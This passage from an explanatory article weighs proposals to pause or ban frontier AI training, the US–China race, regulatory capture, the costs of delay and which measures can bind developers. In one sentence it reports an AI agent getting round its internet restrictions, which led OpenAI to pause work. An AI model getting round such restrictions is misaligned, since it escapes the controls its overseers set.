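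Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI also told reporters that the legal waiting periods were too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a more basic objection. They argued that nobody knows how to tell reliably how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator who judges models one at a time could approve dangerous ones. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by forbidding large runs whether or not anyone can show that they are dangerous, but this would also forbid many harmless ones.

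### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each of his proposed waits delayed American companies by a full 90 days, four of them would use up a year's lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, at least in pushing beyond the best existing models, and Chinese developers would slow down too if they depend on copying American ones.

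Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while seeking an agreement with it. The chip controls would lengthen the American lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

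Scher and colleagues reply that nobody wins if the first developer to finish can't control what it has built. They agree that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why their plan requires both countries. This disagreement is mostly about friendliness. If careful developers can make a smarter-than-human system safe, as Amodei believes, it matters a great deal who builds one first, but a lead is worthless if nobody can. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China and how much from confidence in his own methods.

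### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan gives officials power over the whole industry without explaining how to keep them honest. He also thinks that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" will protect those companies from competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04 percent of a company's income if it earns $50 billion and 40 percent if it earns $50 million.

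A high threshold for computing power addresses much of the second objection, because most small companies never use that much to train a model. But it doesn't prevent the largest companies from shaping the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A ban is less open to this kind of influence than a licence, because the companies with the most to gain from smarter-than-human AI would lose the most from a ban.

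MIRI's plan raises greater worries about government power, because it involves tracking researchers and inspecting private computers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They think the alternative is worse, since a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

### What a delay would cost

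Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A decades-long ban could therefore lead to many deaths, even if narrow medical AI continued to improve.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. A one percent chance of human extinction is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Removing a 10 percent risk entirely would justify a delay of about 13 years, or about 53 years if AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths.

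The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would justify a longer delay. It also assumes the delay works. If careful countries obey a ten-year ban while another country secretly builds general intelligence, the ban loses ten years of benefits and may add no safety.

### What would bind a developer that refuses?

Companies did stop some work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and the pause lasted until the company was confident of its safeguards. Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In November it postponed the start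 of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

Both companies chose when to stop and could choose when to resume. Their competitors did not have to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators as much access as an employee has. Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but they can't make it stop.

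The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. Neither limits what the two countries may build, but the think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying future limits.

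Some measures have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the California law and keeps another as its real policy.

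Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order them off the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of $50 billion that expects to gain $10 billion by being first would still profit even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Losing the European market would hurt more, but a developer that uses its best system only for its own research has not put that system on the market.

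The American government has already overruled AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those actions restricted who could use finished models, so they wouldn't have stopped either company from training a more capable one. The Sanders bill would prohibit such training, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders intends to revive it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump could veto it.

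| Measure | A company that refuses | A foreign state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses and the White House accord | No legal penalty | No effect |
| US–China channel and dialogue | No effect | Other countries may get a warning |
| California's SB 53 | Fines | No effect |
| EU AI Act | Fines, loss of the European market | No effect |
| US export controls | May have to suspend a model | Fewer advanced chips |
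| Sanders–Casar bill, if passed | Prison, loss of permission to operate | No effect unless other countries agree |
| MIRI's draft, if adopted | National bans and chip inspections | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

None of the laws in the table that are already in force limits how capable a system a company may train for its own use. A national ban with inspections and prison sentences could restrain a reckless company, because the company needs chips, electricity and staff in a country where police can reach them. A smaller state might also be restrained, because it probably can't make the chips it needs. But nobody could safely use force to make the United States or China comply, so an agreement between them would last only as long as each government feared the system more than it feared the other country building it first.
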